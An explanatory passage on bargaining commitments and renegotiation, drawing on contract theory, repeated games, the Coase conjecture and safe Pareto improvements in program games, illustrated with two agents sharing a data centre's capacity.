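Such locks have a drawback when both agents have them and their demands clash. If A gives notice first, it becomes free while B is still locked in for at least another 2.3 months. A then does better by taking 40% at once than by waiting for half. The agent that gives notice first therefore gets the smaller share, so both may prolong the deadlock in the hope that the other will give notice. Paid exits create the same waiting game. A fixed end date avoids it because neither agent has to act. The data centre could also avoid it by treating any clash it detects as notice from both sides.

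### What somebody has to observe

The choice between these exits depends partly on who enforces the agreement. The table lists what a court or a shared ledger would need to apply each one, and what the other agent needs to know to rely on it.

| | A court must establish | A ledger must receive | The other agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid exit** | That the agent left and what it agreed to pay | An exit message and a deposit that covers the penalty | That the deposit exists and what might tempt the agent to leave |
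| **Trigger** | Whether the event happened and whether anyone caused it | A report of the event from a reliable source | That it can check the event or trust whoever does |
| **Notice** | When notice was given and whether service and payment continued | A dated notice and a record of service | How long the agent is still bound |

Paid exits need the least evidence and suit a ledger best. The ledger can hold the penalty in advance and pay it out as soon as an agent leaves, but the money sits idle for as long as the contract lasts. Courts don't need a deposit, but American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the loss, so a seller facing the penalty of 10 in the first example might not have to pay it. A ledger would collect all 10, even if the figure was a mistake.

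Triggers are the hardest exit for a ledger to enforce, because it has to rely on a data feed for events outside it. Whoever controls that feed can release A or keep it bound, so a trigger worth 40 points to B gives B a reason to spend nearly that much on corrupting the feed. A court can hear witnesses and ask whether B caused the event, but it may not rule until the capacity has stood idle for months.

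Notice falls between the two. A ledger can prove when the message was sent, but not whether B kept up the service during the final six months or let it deteriorate. This is less of a problem when agents divide computing capacity, because the company that runs the data centre already meters what each agent uses.

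## Why permission to renegotiate can undo a commitment

Paid exits, triggers and notice periods let one party leave an agreement on its own, but renegotiation needs the consent of everyone the agreement binds. They will replace it only if each of them prefers the new terms at that moment. Even so, allowing renegotiation can leave all of them worse off than a ban on changes would, because parties who foresee the change behave differently beforehand.

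Suppose A and B each promise to use no more than half of the data centre, and they instruct the company that runs it to shut both of them out for a month if either breaks the promise. The threat works as long as both believe it. But once A has broken the promise, a shutdown would hurt B as well as A, so both would ask the company to cancel it. If they foresee this, the threat deters neither of them. Both break their promises, and the congestion leaves each worse off than if both had kept them.

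A bargaining threat fails even more easily if its target can release the agent that made it. If B's consent is enough to free A from its demand for 60%, B can refuse the remaining 40% and offer to release A in exchange for an even split. A would otherwise get nothing, so it agrees, and the commitment has achieved nothing. Schelling's house buyer reduced this danger by betting with a third party.

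Writing "no changes" into the contract doesn't help much, because courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1919 that "those who make a contract, may unmake it", including any clause that forbids a change. Smart contracts have a reputation for rigidity, but they can often be changed too. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2021) cites a count in which the issuers of 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised finance protocols had a key that let them change or stop the code.

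### Agreements that nobody will want to replace

Many otherwise good agreements are not renegotiation-proof, because a time comes when all the parties would prefer to replace them. Attar and colleagues credit the economist Mathias Dewatripont with first explaining why, in 1989. A contract that gives people the right incentives often does so by prescribing something wasteful, such as a shutdown or a risky wage. Once people have acted, whether or not the incentive influenced them, the waste no longer serves a purpose and everyone would like to avoid it.

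Theorists can nevertheless often restrict their attention to agreements that the parties never renegotiate. Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) explain why in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*. Suppose everyone expects an employer to replace his first contract with a second. If he offered the second contract at the start, the worker would behave the same way, since she was already responding to the terms she expected to end up with. He would not replace this contract later, because if a third were better for him and acceptable to the worker, he would have chosen it when he replaced the first. The employer can therefore achieve the same result with a contract that he never changes.

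Real parties may still renegotiate. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the employer does equally well with a simple contract that he later softens. The argument requires the employer to make all the offers and assumes both sides foresee what will happen. If A and B discover a possibility that neither had conceived of, a new agreement may help both without having weakened the old one.

### Removing the risk after the work is done

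Fudenberg and Tirole mainly study a worker whose effort the employer can't see. The employer can propose a new contract after she has done the work but before anyone knows the result. The wait for the result can be long, as when a manager chooses a product whose success won't be known for years.

Attar and colleagues use a numerical example, for a related purpose, that fits this case. A good result is worth 1,300 to the employer and a bad one is worth 100. The chance of a good result is 75% if the worker works hard and 25% if she doesn't. Her satisfaction is the square root of her wage, minus 2 if she works hard, and she can get a satisfaction of 10 elsewhere. The square root makes her averse to risk, because each extra unit of pay adds less satisfaction than the one before. The cheapest contract that makes her willing to take the job and work hard pays 169 after a good result and 81 after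 a bad one. The table compares this contract with a fixed wage.

| Pay | Her satisfaction if she works hard | Her satisfaction if she doesn't | Average wage if she works hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **169 or 81, depending on the result** | 10 | 10 | 147 |
| **144 whatever the result** | 10 | 12 | 144 |

Under the risky contract, she gets 10 whether or not she works hard, so a slightly larger bonus would make her prefer to work hard. The employer then earns 1,000 − 147 = 853 on average.

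Once she has worked hard, the risk in her pay serves no purpose, so the employer can offer her a fixed 145 instead. This saves him 2 on average and leaves her slightly better off. But if she expects such an offer, she won't work hard, because a fixed wage of 144 or more without the effort gives her at least 12. An employer who foresees this may as well pay a fixed 100 and expect no effort, which earns him 300. The worker still gets 10, so only the employer loses. If she had enough bargaining power to claim part of the 853, she would lose too.

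The employer can do better than 300, but he can't get hard work with certainty. If he were certain that the worker had worked hard, he would always offer to remove the risk from her pay. He holds back because she may have taken it easy. He can let her choose, after she has decided how hard to work, between a fixed wage of 100 and a risky wage of 169 or 81. A worker who took it easy picks the fixed wage, and one who worked hard picks the risky one. If the employer then makes the risky wage safer, he also has to raise the fixed wage to keep a worker who took it easy from switching. Raising the fixed wage from 100 to 102 would save him about 0.3 on a worker who had worked hard and cost him 2 on one who hadn't. That is worthwhile only if he is more than about 87% sure that she worked hard.

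In general, let p and q be the chances of a good result with and without hard work, and let c(u) be the wage that gives a satisfaction of u before the cost of effort. Let u₁ and u₂ be her satisfaction from the risky wage after a good and a bad result, and u₀ her satisfaction from the fixed wage. Fudenberg and Tirole's condition for the contract to survive is that the probability x of hard work satisfies

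x/(1 − x) ≤ (p − q)c′(u₀) / (p(1 − p)[c′(u₁) − c′(u₂)]).

Here c(u) = u², so the right-hand side is 0.5 × 20 / (0.1875 × 8), or about 6.7. If the employer pays the worker no more than she needs, the highest possible x is 20/23, about 87%. His average profit falls from 853 to about 781 because he can't rule out renegotiation. He could raise x a little by paying her more, since she minds risk less as she gets richer, but in this example the extra pay costs more than it brings in.

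Fudenberg and Tirole show that the worker doesn't have to choose at random with exactly the right odds. If workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and employers can't observe the difference, those who dislike it least work hard and the rest don't. To an employer, this looks the same as one worker choosing at random.

The problem disappears if the worker doesn't mind risk, because then there is nothing to gain from insuring her. This could apply to some software agents. If B's designers make it care only about its average earnings, A can let B's pay depend on results and have no reason to change the contract afterwards. But the firm that owns B may still mind a large loss, and that firm may be the one that signs the new contract.

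### Who may propose a change

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the employer makes the new offer. Wickelgren's *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (2003) compares this with two later papers, Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995), in which the worker makes it. In those papers, a contract can again make the worker certain to work hard. If she asks for a safer wage, the employer infers that she shirked and refuses. A worker who did work hard would also like a safer wage, but asking for one would make her look like a shirker, so the original contract stays in place.

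That inference is weak, because the employer need not assume that a worker who asks for insurance has shirked. A hard worker has just as good a reason to want it. Fudenberg and Tirole report that their result holds even when the worker makes the offers, if the contract has to meet a stricter standard of renegotiation-proofness.

Wickelgren shows that when both sides know how many rounds of offers there will be, the outcome doesn't depend on who makes the last offer. If the employer makes an offer in any round, Fudenberg and Tirole's result holds again in full. When his turn comes, an employer who is sure that the worker worked hard will offer her a fixed wage. She can expect that offer whatever she proposed earlier, so he can learn nothing about her effort from her earlier silence. Her later offers can't restore her incentive to work either, because they would have to put risk back into her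 wage, and no such change could make both sides better off.

The problem gets worse if nobody knows which round will be the last. The result could arrive at any moment, so the worker has to choose between the fixed and the risky wage straight away. The employer learns from her choice how hard she worked. If the result doesn't arrive that round, he can use this information to make another offer, and a contract that would have survived one round of renegotiation no longer does. Wickelgren finds that the highest possible chance that the worker works hard falls, and that achieving any given chance costs the employer more.

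A rule about who speaks last would therefore do little for A and B. If A hires B, their code would have to keep A from proposing any change between B's work and its result. Shortening that gap would also help. If the data centre could measure the result as soon as B finished, A would have no time to remove the risk.

### Punishments that both sides would cancel

This weakness also affects agreements without contracts, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which only the fear of retaliation keeps A and B cooperating. Each gets 2 in a month when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

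The simplest threat is to defect forever after any betrayal. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff a month from now. Cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − δ), while defecting once is worth 3 now and 1 in every later month, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

But suppose B does defect. From then on, both agents are supposed to get 1 a month when they could each get 2. B can propose that they resume cooperating, and A gains by agreeing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that the original threat is inconsistent, because agents who believe that cooperation can last have no reason to abandon it forever after one defection. And if B expects A to forgive it, B expects to get 3 this month and lose nothing afterwards, so it will defect whenever it can.

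A better punishment hurts only the offender. After B defects, B must cooperate for one month while A defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The table shows B's payoff followed by A's under each response.

| | Month of B's defection | Next month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permanent punishment** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Forgiveness** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **One month of penance** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

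A now gets 3 during the punishment, compared with 2 if it forgives B, so it will refuse to cancel. B can't offer A more, because 3 is the most A can get in any month.

B must also be willing to go through with its penance. If B refuses and defects again, it gets 1 that month instead of 0, but it must then do its penance the next month and get 0 instead of 2. B therefore accepts the penance if 2δ ≥ 1. The same condition applies to the original defection, which gains B 1 and then loses it 2 in the month of penance. The whole scheme therefore holds when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for a permanent punishment that nobody could cancel. At a discount rate of 10% a month, δ is about 0.9 if the agents deal with each other monthly, and it would fall to 1/2 if they dealt only once every 6.9 months.

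Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit him with correcting a claim in their early drafts and with showing that mutual cooperation requires no more patience when players can renegotiate than when they can't.

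The scheme needs the agents to agree on who cheated. If A and B each think the other overran first, each will wait for the other's penance and treat its absence as a new offence. The data centre's meters could settle most such disputes, but not one between agents with different standards of what counts as an offence, like Kokotajlo's two punishers of bullies.

In other games, renegotiation does limit what the players can agree on. Farrell and Maskin examine two firms that secretly share a market and can only punish each other by competing harder. If the firms are patient and compete by choosing how much to produce, they can sustain a division of the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than about 11% of it. If they compete on price, each needs almost 32%. A 70–30 split would therefore be sustainable when they compete on quantity but not when they compete on price. Without renegotiation,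 patient firms could sustain far more lopsided divisions. Renegotiation rules these out because the firm with the larger share has to earn at least as much while it punishes as it does normally. A firm that already gets 90% of the profit can't easily hurt its rival without hurting itself, so it prefers to forgive.

In one variant of rock, paper, scissors, renegotiation rules out cooperation. A player gets 1 for winning a round and nothing for losing or tying. The players would do best to take turns winning, which gives each an average of 1/2 a round, compared with 1/3 from random play. But either player can hold the other's payoff down only by accepting an equally low one. The two can therefore never agree on a punishment that one of them would want to carry out, so they are left with 1/3 each.

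These results use what Farrell and Maskin call weak renegotiation-proofness, which only requires that the players never all prefer to jump to another part of the same agreement. The strong version also requires that they never all prefer a different weakly renegotiation-proof agreement, but some games have no agreement that meets this standard. Baliga and Evans (2000) show that strongly renegotiation-proof agreements do exist if the players are patient and have enough money to pay each other. As the players become more patient, these agreements can achieve almost any efficient outcome that leaves each player better off than it could be alone. For A and B, this favours a fine that the offender pays to the victim over a shutdown that hurts both.

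### Price cuts and hidden reports

A party can be tempted to abandon its own commitment when it learns something new. Suppose a seller has one durable item and doesn't know whether the buyer values it at 3 or at 1, but thinks there is a 95% chance that the value is 3. If the seller could commit to a price of 3 forever, it would earn 2.85 on average. But if the buyer refuses, the seller will conclude that the value is probably 1 and will want to cut the price. The buyer would welcome the cut, so neither party would block it.

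A buyer who values the item at 3 can foresee this. If it expects a price of 1 in the next period, it will pay at most 3 − 2δ now, which is 1.20 if δ is 0.9 and 1.02 if δ is 0.99. The more often the seller can change the price, the less the buyer loses by waiting, and the closer the first price has to be to 1. This is the Coase conjecture, which the economist Ronald Coase described in 1972. A monopolist who can revise its price quickly ends up selling almost at once, for little more than the lowest value that any buyer might have. Unlike in the earlier examples, one party benefits here, because the buyer gets a lower price.

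Brzustowski and colleagues show that the seller can avoid this result even if it cannot bind itself. In their model, the seller can offer a contract that runs over many periods, but at the start of any period it can discard the contract and offer a new one without asking the buyer. The contract can contain information hidden from the seller, which is lost if the seller replaces the contract.

With the values above, their formulas give the following contract:

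1. The buyer privately tells the contract whether its value is 3 or 1.
2. If the buyer reports 3, the contract sells it the item at once with a probability of about 97%, for about 1.77. If the buyer reports 1, nothing happens in the first period.
3. In each later period, the contract sells with the same small probability whatever the buyer reported, at a price equal to the reported value. When δ is 0.99, this probability is about 1.5%.

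If there is no sale in the first period, the seller thinks there is only a one-third chance that the buyer's value is 3. It could discard the contract and start again, but it would lose the buyer's report and could then earn at most 1 on average, for example by selling immediately at a price of 1. Keeping the slow contract is worth about 1.01, because it still charges 3 to a buyer who reported 3, so the seller keeps it. A buyer with a value of 3 who reports 1 will eventually get the item for 1, but the delay reduces the benefit from 2 to 1.2. Reporting truthfully is also worth 1.2, so the buyer has no reason to lie.

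The seller earns 1.71 on average, well below the 2.85 it could get with full commitment, but this average doesn't fall towards 1 as the periods get shorter. The result is for the seller's best equilibrium, so the seller may earn less. It also depends on contracts that last more than one period. Brzustowski and colleagues cite work by Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta in which the Coase conjecture still holds because the seller can use only one-period contracts.

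A could use such a contract to sell spare capacity to B without knowing how badly B needs it. B would send its report to a program that A can switch off but can't read. Brzustowski and colleagues suggest that on a public ledger, B could encrypt the report, keep the key, and enter the key in each period.

When a contract can be renegotiated, it is sometimes better not to collect information that would otherwise be useful. *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) describes an owner who insures a manager against the risk that a task is difficult. Only the manager knows how easily others could take over part of the work. He invests in equipment first and hires staff later, and his budget can depend on whichever of these choices the owner observes. The contract keeps staffing inefficiently low for any manager who says the task is hard, so that a manager with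 an easy task has no reason to lie. But if the owner sees the equipment before staff are hired, she may learn whether the task really is hard. Both sides then want to raise staffing to the efficient level, which removes the protection against false claims.

If the two could rule out renegotiation, extra information would never hurt them. Since they can't, they may do better if the owner leaves the equipment unmonitored, particularly when staff are cheap compared with equipment and tasks vary widely. The owner's ignorance is believable if monitoring can only start at the outset. A and B could likewise agree that the data centre's meters will report only a monthly total, so that early readings can't lead to renegotiation mid-month.

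### A coin toss that only one side can see

Attar and colleagues also use hidden information, but they aim to recover everything that full commitment would achieve. They return to the example of the employer who can't see his worker's effort. The worker gets a secret way to retaliate if the employer tries to renegotiate.

The contract lets her submit one of two private reports after any new offer from the employer and before she answers him. "Status quo" keeps the original wages. "Renegotiation" triggers a fair coin toss and changes her wages, and only she sees how the coin lands. The wages in the paper's example are as follows.

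| Her report | Coin | Wage after a good or a bad result | Worth to her if she worked hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status quo** | Either | 169 or 81 | 10 |
| **Renegotiation** | Heads | 121 or 49 | 8 |
| **Renegotiation** | Tails | 225 or 121 | 12 |

Suppose the worker has worked hard and the employer offers a fixed 144, which is worth 10 to her. She reports "renegotiation". If the coin lands heads, her old contract is worth only 8, so she accepts the 144. If it lands tails, her old contract is worth 12, so she turns the offer down and the employer pays her 199 on average. His expected wage bill is 171.5, compared with 147 if he had made no offer.

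No other offer does better. The cheapest one she would accept is a fixed wage just above 100. He would pay that after heads and 199 after tails, for an average of about 149.5. To make her accept after tails as well, he would have to offer at least 196. He therefore makes no offer. She reports "status quo", keeps the risk in her pay and works hard with certainty, and he earns the full 853. The coin is never tossed. Attar and colleagues also show that a version with a small penalty for low effort leaves the worker no other sensible choice.

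An ordinary random wage wouldn't work, because neither side would know how the coin had landed when she answered the offer. She must know the result by then, without him knowing it. He must not see her report either, or he could make an offer that was valid only if she had chosen "status quo". Yet a court must eventually be able to check the report and the coin to enforce the right wage. The contract therefore keeps both secret during any renegotiation and reveals them only if the original contract goes ahead.

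*Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) described an earlier form of this mechanism, in which the contract acts as a mediator that exchanges private messages with the worker. It argued that the law gives the worker time to consult the mediator, because the doctrine of duress protects a person's chance to seek advice before signing new terms. The 2026 paper relies instead on the rule that both sides must consent to a change, so the employer can't take away her right to send the report or make an offer expire before she has used that right.

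Both papers explain how a smart contract could replace the mediator. A public ledger can't easily show a coin toss to only one person, so the 2026 version makes the coin public and gives the worker two "renegotiation" reports, one that raises her wages on tails and one that raises them on heads. She records a hash of her report, as in the Boomerang protocol, so the employer can't tell which side of the coin helps her. Attar and colleagues publish working code but present it as a demonstration. The code bases the coin toss on a clock reading, holds no money in reserve, and relies on the employer to report the result of the work.

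The mechanism needs several assumptions:

- The contract must be able to vary the worker's pay enough to make every offer unprofitable. Attar and colleagues first prove their result for wages without upper or lower limits, then extend it to some cases where wages can't fall below a minimum.
- A new contract must replace the old one completely. If the employer can add a second contract on top, he can promise to top up her pay to a fixed amount only if the first contract pays 169 or 81. She then reports "status quo" and accepts, and the risk is gone. Attar and colleagues describe a modified mechanism that prevents this by paying a fixed wage after a bad result, so that the payment doesn't reveal her report.
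- The employer must be unable to learn her report before she answers his offer.

Who makes the offers matters less here than in the older models. Attar and colleagues say their approach also works if the worker makes the offers and the employer sends the secret report. It also works with unlimited rounds if each round may be the last, though they show only that full commitment is then one possible outcome. Wickelgren found that ordinary contracts perform worst in this setting.

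Secrecy is the hardest of these assumptions to guarantee on a ledger. A hash hides the worker's report from the employer, but she can still show it to him. He can offer her a fixed 145 if she first hands over her report and the random characters behind the hash, and they prove she chose "status quo". If she agrees, she gets slightly more than 10. If she chooses "renegotiation" instead, the offer lapses and the coin gives her 10 on average. She therefore does better by cooperating with him, which again removes the risk from her pay. If A and B used this design, the one that sent the report would have to be unable to prove what it had reported.

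## Programs that renegotiate when their demands clash

If two agents can later agree to replace a commitment, they may cancel the threat that made it useful. They can limit this danger by deciding, before making any demands, what should replace a deadlock. The replacement has to be better for both than the deadlock, but it must not reward either agent for causing one. If the agents can read each other's code, they can write such a rule into the programs that make their demands.

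### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* uses a one-off version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation brings each player 2 and mutual defection brings each 1. Without readable code, both defect. But both cooperate if each submits a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, an idea that goes back to the economist Preston McAfee in 1984. A player who switched to a program that always defects would get 1 instead of 2, because the programs would no longer match and the other would defect too.

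Readable code helps less when the players disagree about which outcome is best. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two AI assistants that have to choose a time for their principals to meet. The meeting happens only if both assistants pick the same slot. The table shows the first assistant's payoff, then the second's.

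| | Second picks slot 1 | Second picks slot 2 | Second picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first assistant thinks the second may run a program that asks for slot 2 but yields to anyone who always picks slot 1. The first assistant gets 1 for certain if it picks slot 2. If it always picks slot 1, it gets 3 when the other yields and nothing otherwise, so it should insist on slot 1 if it thinks the chance of yielding is above one third. If the second assistant reasons the same way about slot 2, both insist and the principals never meet, because each assistant chose the best program given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs were wrong.

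### The renegotiation program, line by line

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose to wrap each player's original program, which they call the default, in a second program that works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default against it and stop.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Feed that outcome into a renegotiation function, which returns an outcome at least as good for both players. Do the same with the other program's function.
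4. If the two functions return the same outcome, play the corresponding action.
5. If they don't, do what the default would have done in step 2.

In the scheduling example, the defaults demand slots 1 and 2, so the predicted outcome in step 2 is no meeting. If both renegotiation functions replace every mismatch with slot 3, each side gets 1 instead of 0.

By default, A and B each lock in a demand for 60% of the data centre's capacity. Suppose both renegotiation functions replace a deadlock with 40% for each. When the demands clash, 80% of the data centre runs and 20% stays idle. If B uses an ordinary program instead, A's demand stands, and B has to choose between 40% and a deadlock. A deadlock also results if A's function returns an even split and B's returns 40% each, because the proposals don't match. Both agents would be better off with either proposal than with no capacity.

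### Why each player would use it

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements for games that people delegate to representatives. These are changes to the representatives' instructions that leave no party worse off. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning as the war would.

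Let p be the pair of default programs that the players would have submitted in a program game, f(p) the transformed pair, and Uᵢ the payoff of player i. The transformation f is a safe Pareto improvement if Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for both players and every p, and at least one player strictly gains for some p. Wrapping both default programs with the same renegotiation function meets this definition, because the wrapped programs either keep the default outcome or replace it with one that is at least as good for both players.

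This shows that A and B gain if both use the wrapper, but each decides alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare A's payoff with and without the wrapper against every program B might submit. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, A's default runs as before. If B's program renegotiates but makes a different proposal, both defaults run. If the proposals match, A does at least as well as before. So A never loses by using the wrapper, provided that when the two programs don't renegotiate, B's treats A's wrapped program exactly as it would treat the default inside. A may not gain either, so the result also needs a tie-breaking rule, under which a player who is indifferent between the wrapped and unwrapped programs picks the wrapped one.

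The condition on B's behaviour is reasonable, because B gains nothing by punishing A for an offer that B can ignore. But simple programs can violate it by accident. Suppose the second assistant yields only if the first assistant's code reads exactly "always slot 1". If the first assistant wraps that line in a renegotiation program, the code no longer matches, so the second assistant stops yielding and the first loses its favourite slot because it offered to compromise. To avoid this, programs have to respond to what the default inside a wrapper does, which is harder than comparing text.

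### How far they will renegotiate

The basic program works only if both players name the same improvement, so the original dispute can recur over what should replace a deadlock. DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the shared outcomes, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both players. The players must use the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over it, because a player who dislikes one rule can change its set to get the outcome it would have got under another.

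Each player can safely accept a certain minimum. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The Pareto meet minimum gives each player the lowest payoff that it gets in any efficient outcome:

uᵢ(minimum) = the smallest uᵢ(a) among all efficient outcomes a.

In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are a meeting in slot 1, a meeting in slot 2, and any lottery between the two. Each assistant gets 1 from its worst efficient outcome, so the minimum is (1, 1), the same payoffs as in slot 3. For A and B, the efficient outcomes are 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, so the minimum is 40% each.

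To secure this after a deadlock, A adds to its set every outcome that gives B exactly 40% and A between 40% and 60%. B does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome in both additions is 40–40. This protects A against the worst case, and A can still get 60% if B also turns out to accept 60–40. A hasn't offered B more than the 40% B could have had by conceding at the start.

The set must depend on what the other program would accept. Suppose A's original set contains only outcomes that give B 35% or less, and B would accept any outcome that gives A up to 55%. They would settle on 55% for A and 35% for B. If A always added the outcome that gives each program 40%, the rule might pick that instead, and A would lose 15 points. A should add only outcomes that improve on the result it would otherwise get. In this example, those outcomes give B 40% and A at least 55%.

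DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never does worse by extending its set like this, under conditions similar to those for the basic program. The player must expect the other side not to punish the extension, and adding outcomes that are better for both players must never make the rule's outcome worse for either. If both players extend their sets, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum.

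How much this protects the players depends on what they could have demanded. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives another example, in which two countries can split a territory worth 100 in any way, and a war would cost each of them 50. The worst efficient outcome for either country is to hand over everything and get 0. The minimum therefore spares both countries the cost of war but doesn't guarantee either of them any territory. Similarly, if A and B could each demand the whole data centre, their minimum would be zero, which is no better than a deadlock unless the deadlock also led to missed deadlines or retaliation.

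No stronger guarantee holds in general, because a player may have a reason to refuse anything above the minimum. Suppose that after a deadlock, A can either settle for an even split or hold out for 60% and get 40% if that fails. A expects more from holding out if it thinks B is more likely than not to accept 40%. If B thinks the same about A, both hold out and get 40%, which is worse for both than an even split.

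More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even if every round has to leave both players better off. Suppose A expects B to concede more each round and to accept nearly A's favourite outcome in the last one. A's best response is to concede as little as possible in each round. If B expects the same of A, they may finish at 40.1% each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of rounds, some beliefs allowed by their assumptions leave the players arbitrarily close to the minimum.

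The published program also has a flaw. It offers the fallback to any program that uses the same procedure, however little that program will accept, as DiGiovanni notes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 plan. B therefore risks little by narrowing its own set in the hope of getting more than 40%. A could make the offer only to programs that don't bargain harder because of the offer. DiGiovanni expects this to solve the problem but has not yet confirmed it formally.

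### Keeping bargaining power

A could also avoid a deadlock by withdrawing its demand whenever B makes an incompatible one, but this gives B a reason to make high demands. The table shows A's share followed by B's for three versions of A, all of which have demanded 60%.

| | B gives way | B also locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A never backs down** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **A withdraws if the demands clash** | 60, 40 | 40, 60 |
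| **A renegotiates to 40% each** | 60, 40 | 40, 40 |

Unlike withdrawal, renegotiation preserves A's bargaining power. B gains 20 points by clashing with an A that withdraws, but nothing by clashing with one that renegotiates. If B refuses to renegotiate, A's program runs its default, so A's demand doesn't change.

This also distinguishes the scheme from renegotiation with a worker whose effort is hidden. There, the employer uses a risky wage to discourage low effort but replaces it with a fixed one after the work is done, so a worker who foresees this does better by taking it easy. A and B can choose terms that give B no more after a clash than B would have got by conceding to A. They can also read each other's demands, whereas the employer has to guess how hard the worker tried.

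However, the 40–40 division is not renegotiation-proof, because it leaves 20% of the data centre idle and both agents would gain by sharing that out. If they could count on splitting it evenly, B would get 50% from a clash, ten points more than from giving way, and would have a reason to cause one. The programs must therefore be able to stop at the agreed fallback, and the company that runs the data centre must not let the agents' operators change that fallback afterwards.

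### When cheaper conflict raises demands

So far the demands have stayed the same, but A and B choose them knowing that they will lose less from a clash. The figures here come from the same illustrative model used for fixed end dates. With permanent locks and no renegotiation, locking blind is worthwhile only if the other agent has less than a 20% chance of doing the same. If both lock at that rate, each gets 48% on average. Suppose renegotiation now gives each agent 40% whenever they would have deadlocked. If they keep locking at the old rate, 4% of their encounters lead to a clash and the average rises to 49.6%.

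But as with the shortest effective end date, an agent that locks blind now has nothing to lose, so both lock every time and end up with 40% each. A harsher fallback reduces the incentive to lock. If a clash leaves each agent with f percent, locking is the better choice when the probability that the other agent locks is below 10/(50 − f). With a fallback of 20% each, that threshold is one third, and agents that lock at that rate average about 46.7%, still less than the 48% they average without renegotiation.

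This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare each pair of programs with a wrapped version of the same pair. But it means that B may refuse to take part if the prospect of renegotiation leads A to demand more. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that B could impose:

- Participation independence requires A to make the same demand that it would have made if B had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence requires A to make the same demand that it would have made if it had known beforehand that B would not take part.

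A's demand depends on whether it expects B to renegotiate. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will lock in 60%. Without renegotiation, locking in 60% would bring A 42% on average and not locking in would bring 47%, so A would settle for half. If A expects B to renegotiate, locking in 60% brings 54% on average, so A demands 60%. Because the two submit their programs at the same time, B's decision to take part in renegotiation has no effect on A's demand, and participation independence holds. Foreknowledge independence fails because A would have asked for only half if it had known that B would not take part.

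Under participation independence, A's demand doesn't depend on whether B takes part, so B can't weaken its own position by taking part. DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for the stricter condition, but it clearly helps prevent renegotiation from increasing conflict with agents that don't use it. For example, if A raises its demand to 60% because it counts on renegotiation, and B has locked in 60% without a renegotiation program, they deadlock. A would otherwise have taken 40%.

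B may find it hard to check either condition, because B would need to know what A would have demanded in a situation that never arose. A's final code may contain only the number 60%. To show that it didn't raise its demand, A might have to reveal how it chose that number, or commit to its demand before it knew that renegotiation was possible.

### When the agents can't read each other's code

The theorems assume that each player can read the other's program perfectly and trust that it will run as written. They also assume that both players commit independently and at the same time. In a commitment race, A might publish its program early to influence B's. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold without simultaneous commitments, but he thinks it needs closer checking.

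Even readable code may not prevent all punishment. An agent that guards against exploitation may avoid studying its opponent closely and check only whether the opponent uses renegotiation. It could then demand more from every agent that does. A's careful conditions would not help against such an agent, because it never reads them.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises an outsider can check afterwards. In their main example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. They agree to resolve the dispute through a token game, in which each country writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper and both reveal their papers together. They must then carry out a lottery assigned to that pair of answers. The table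 shows the first country's average payoff followed by the second's.

| | Original dispute | After the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second sends its navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both send their navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

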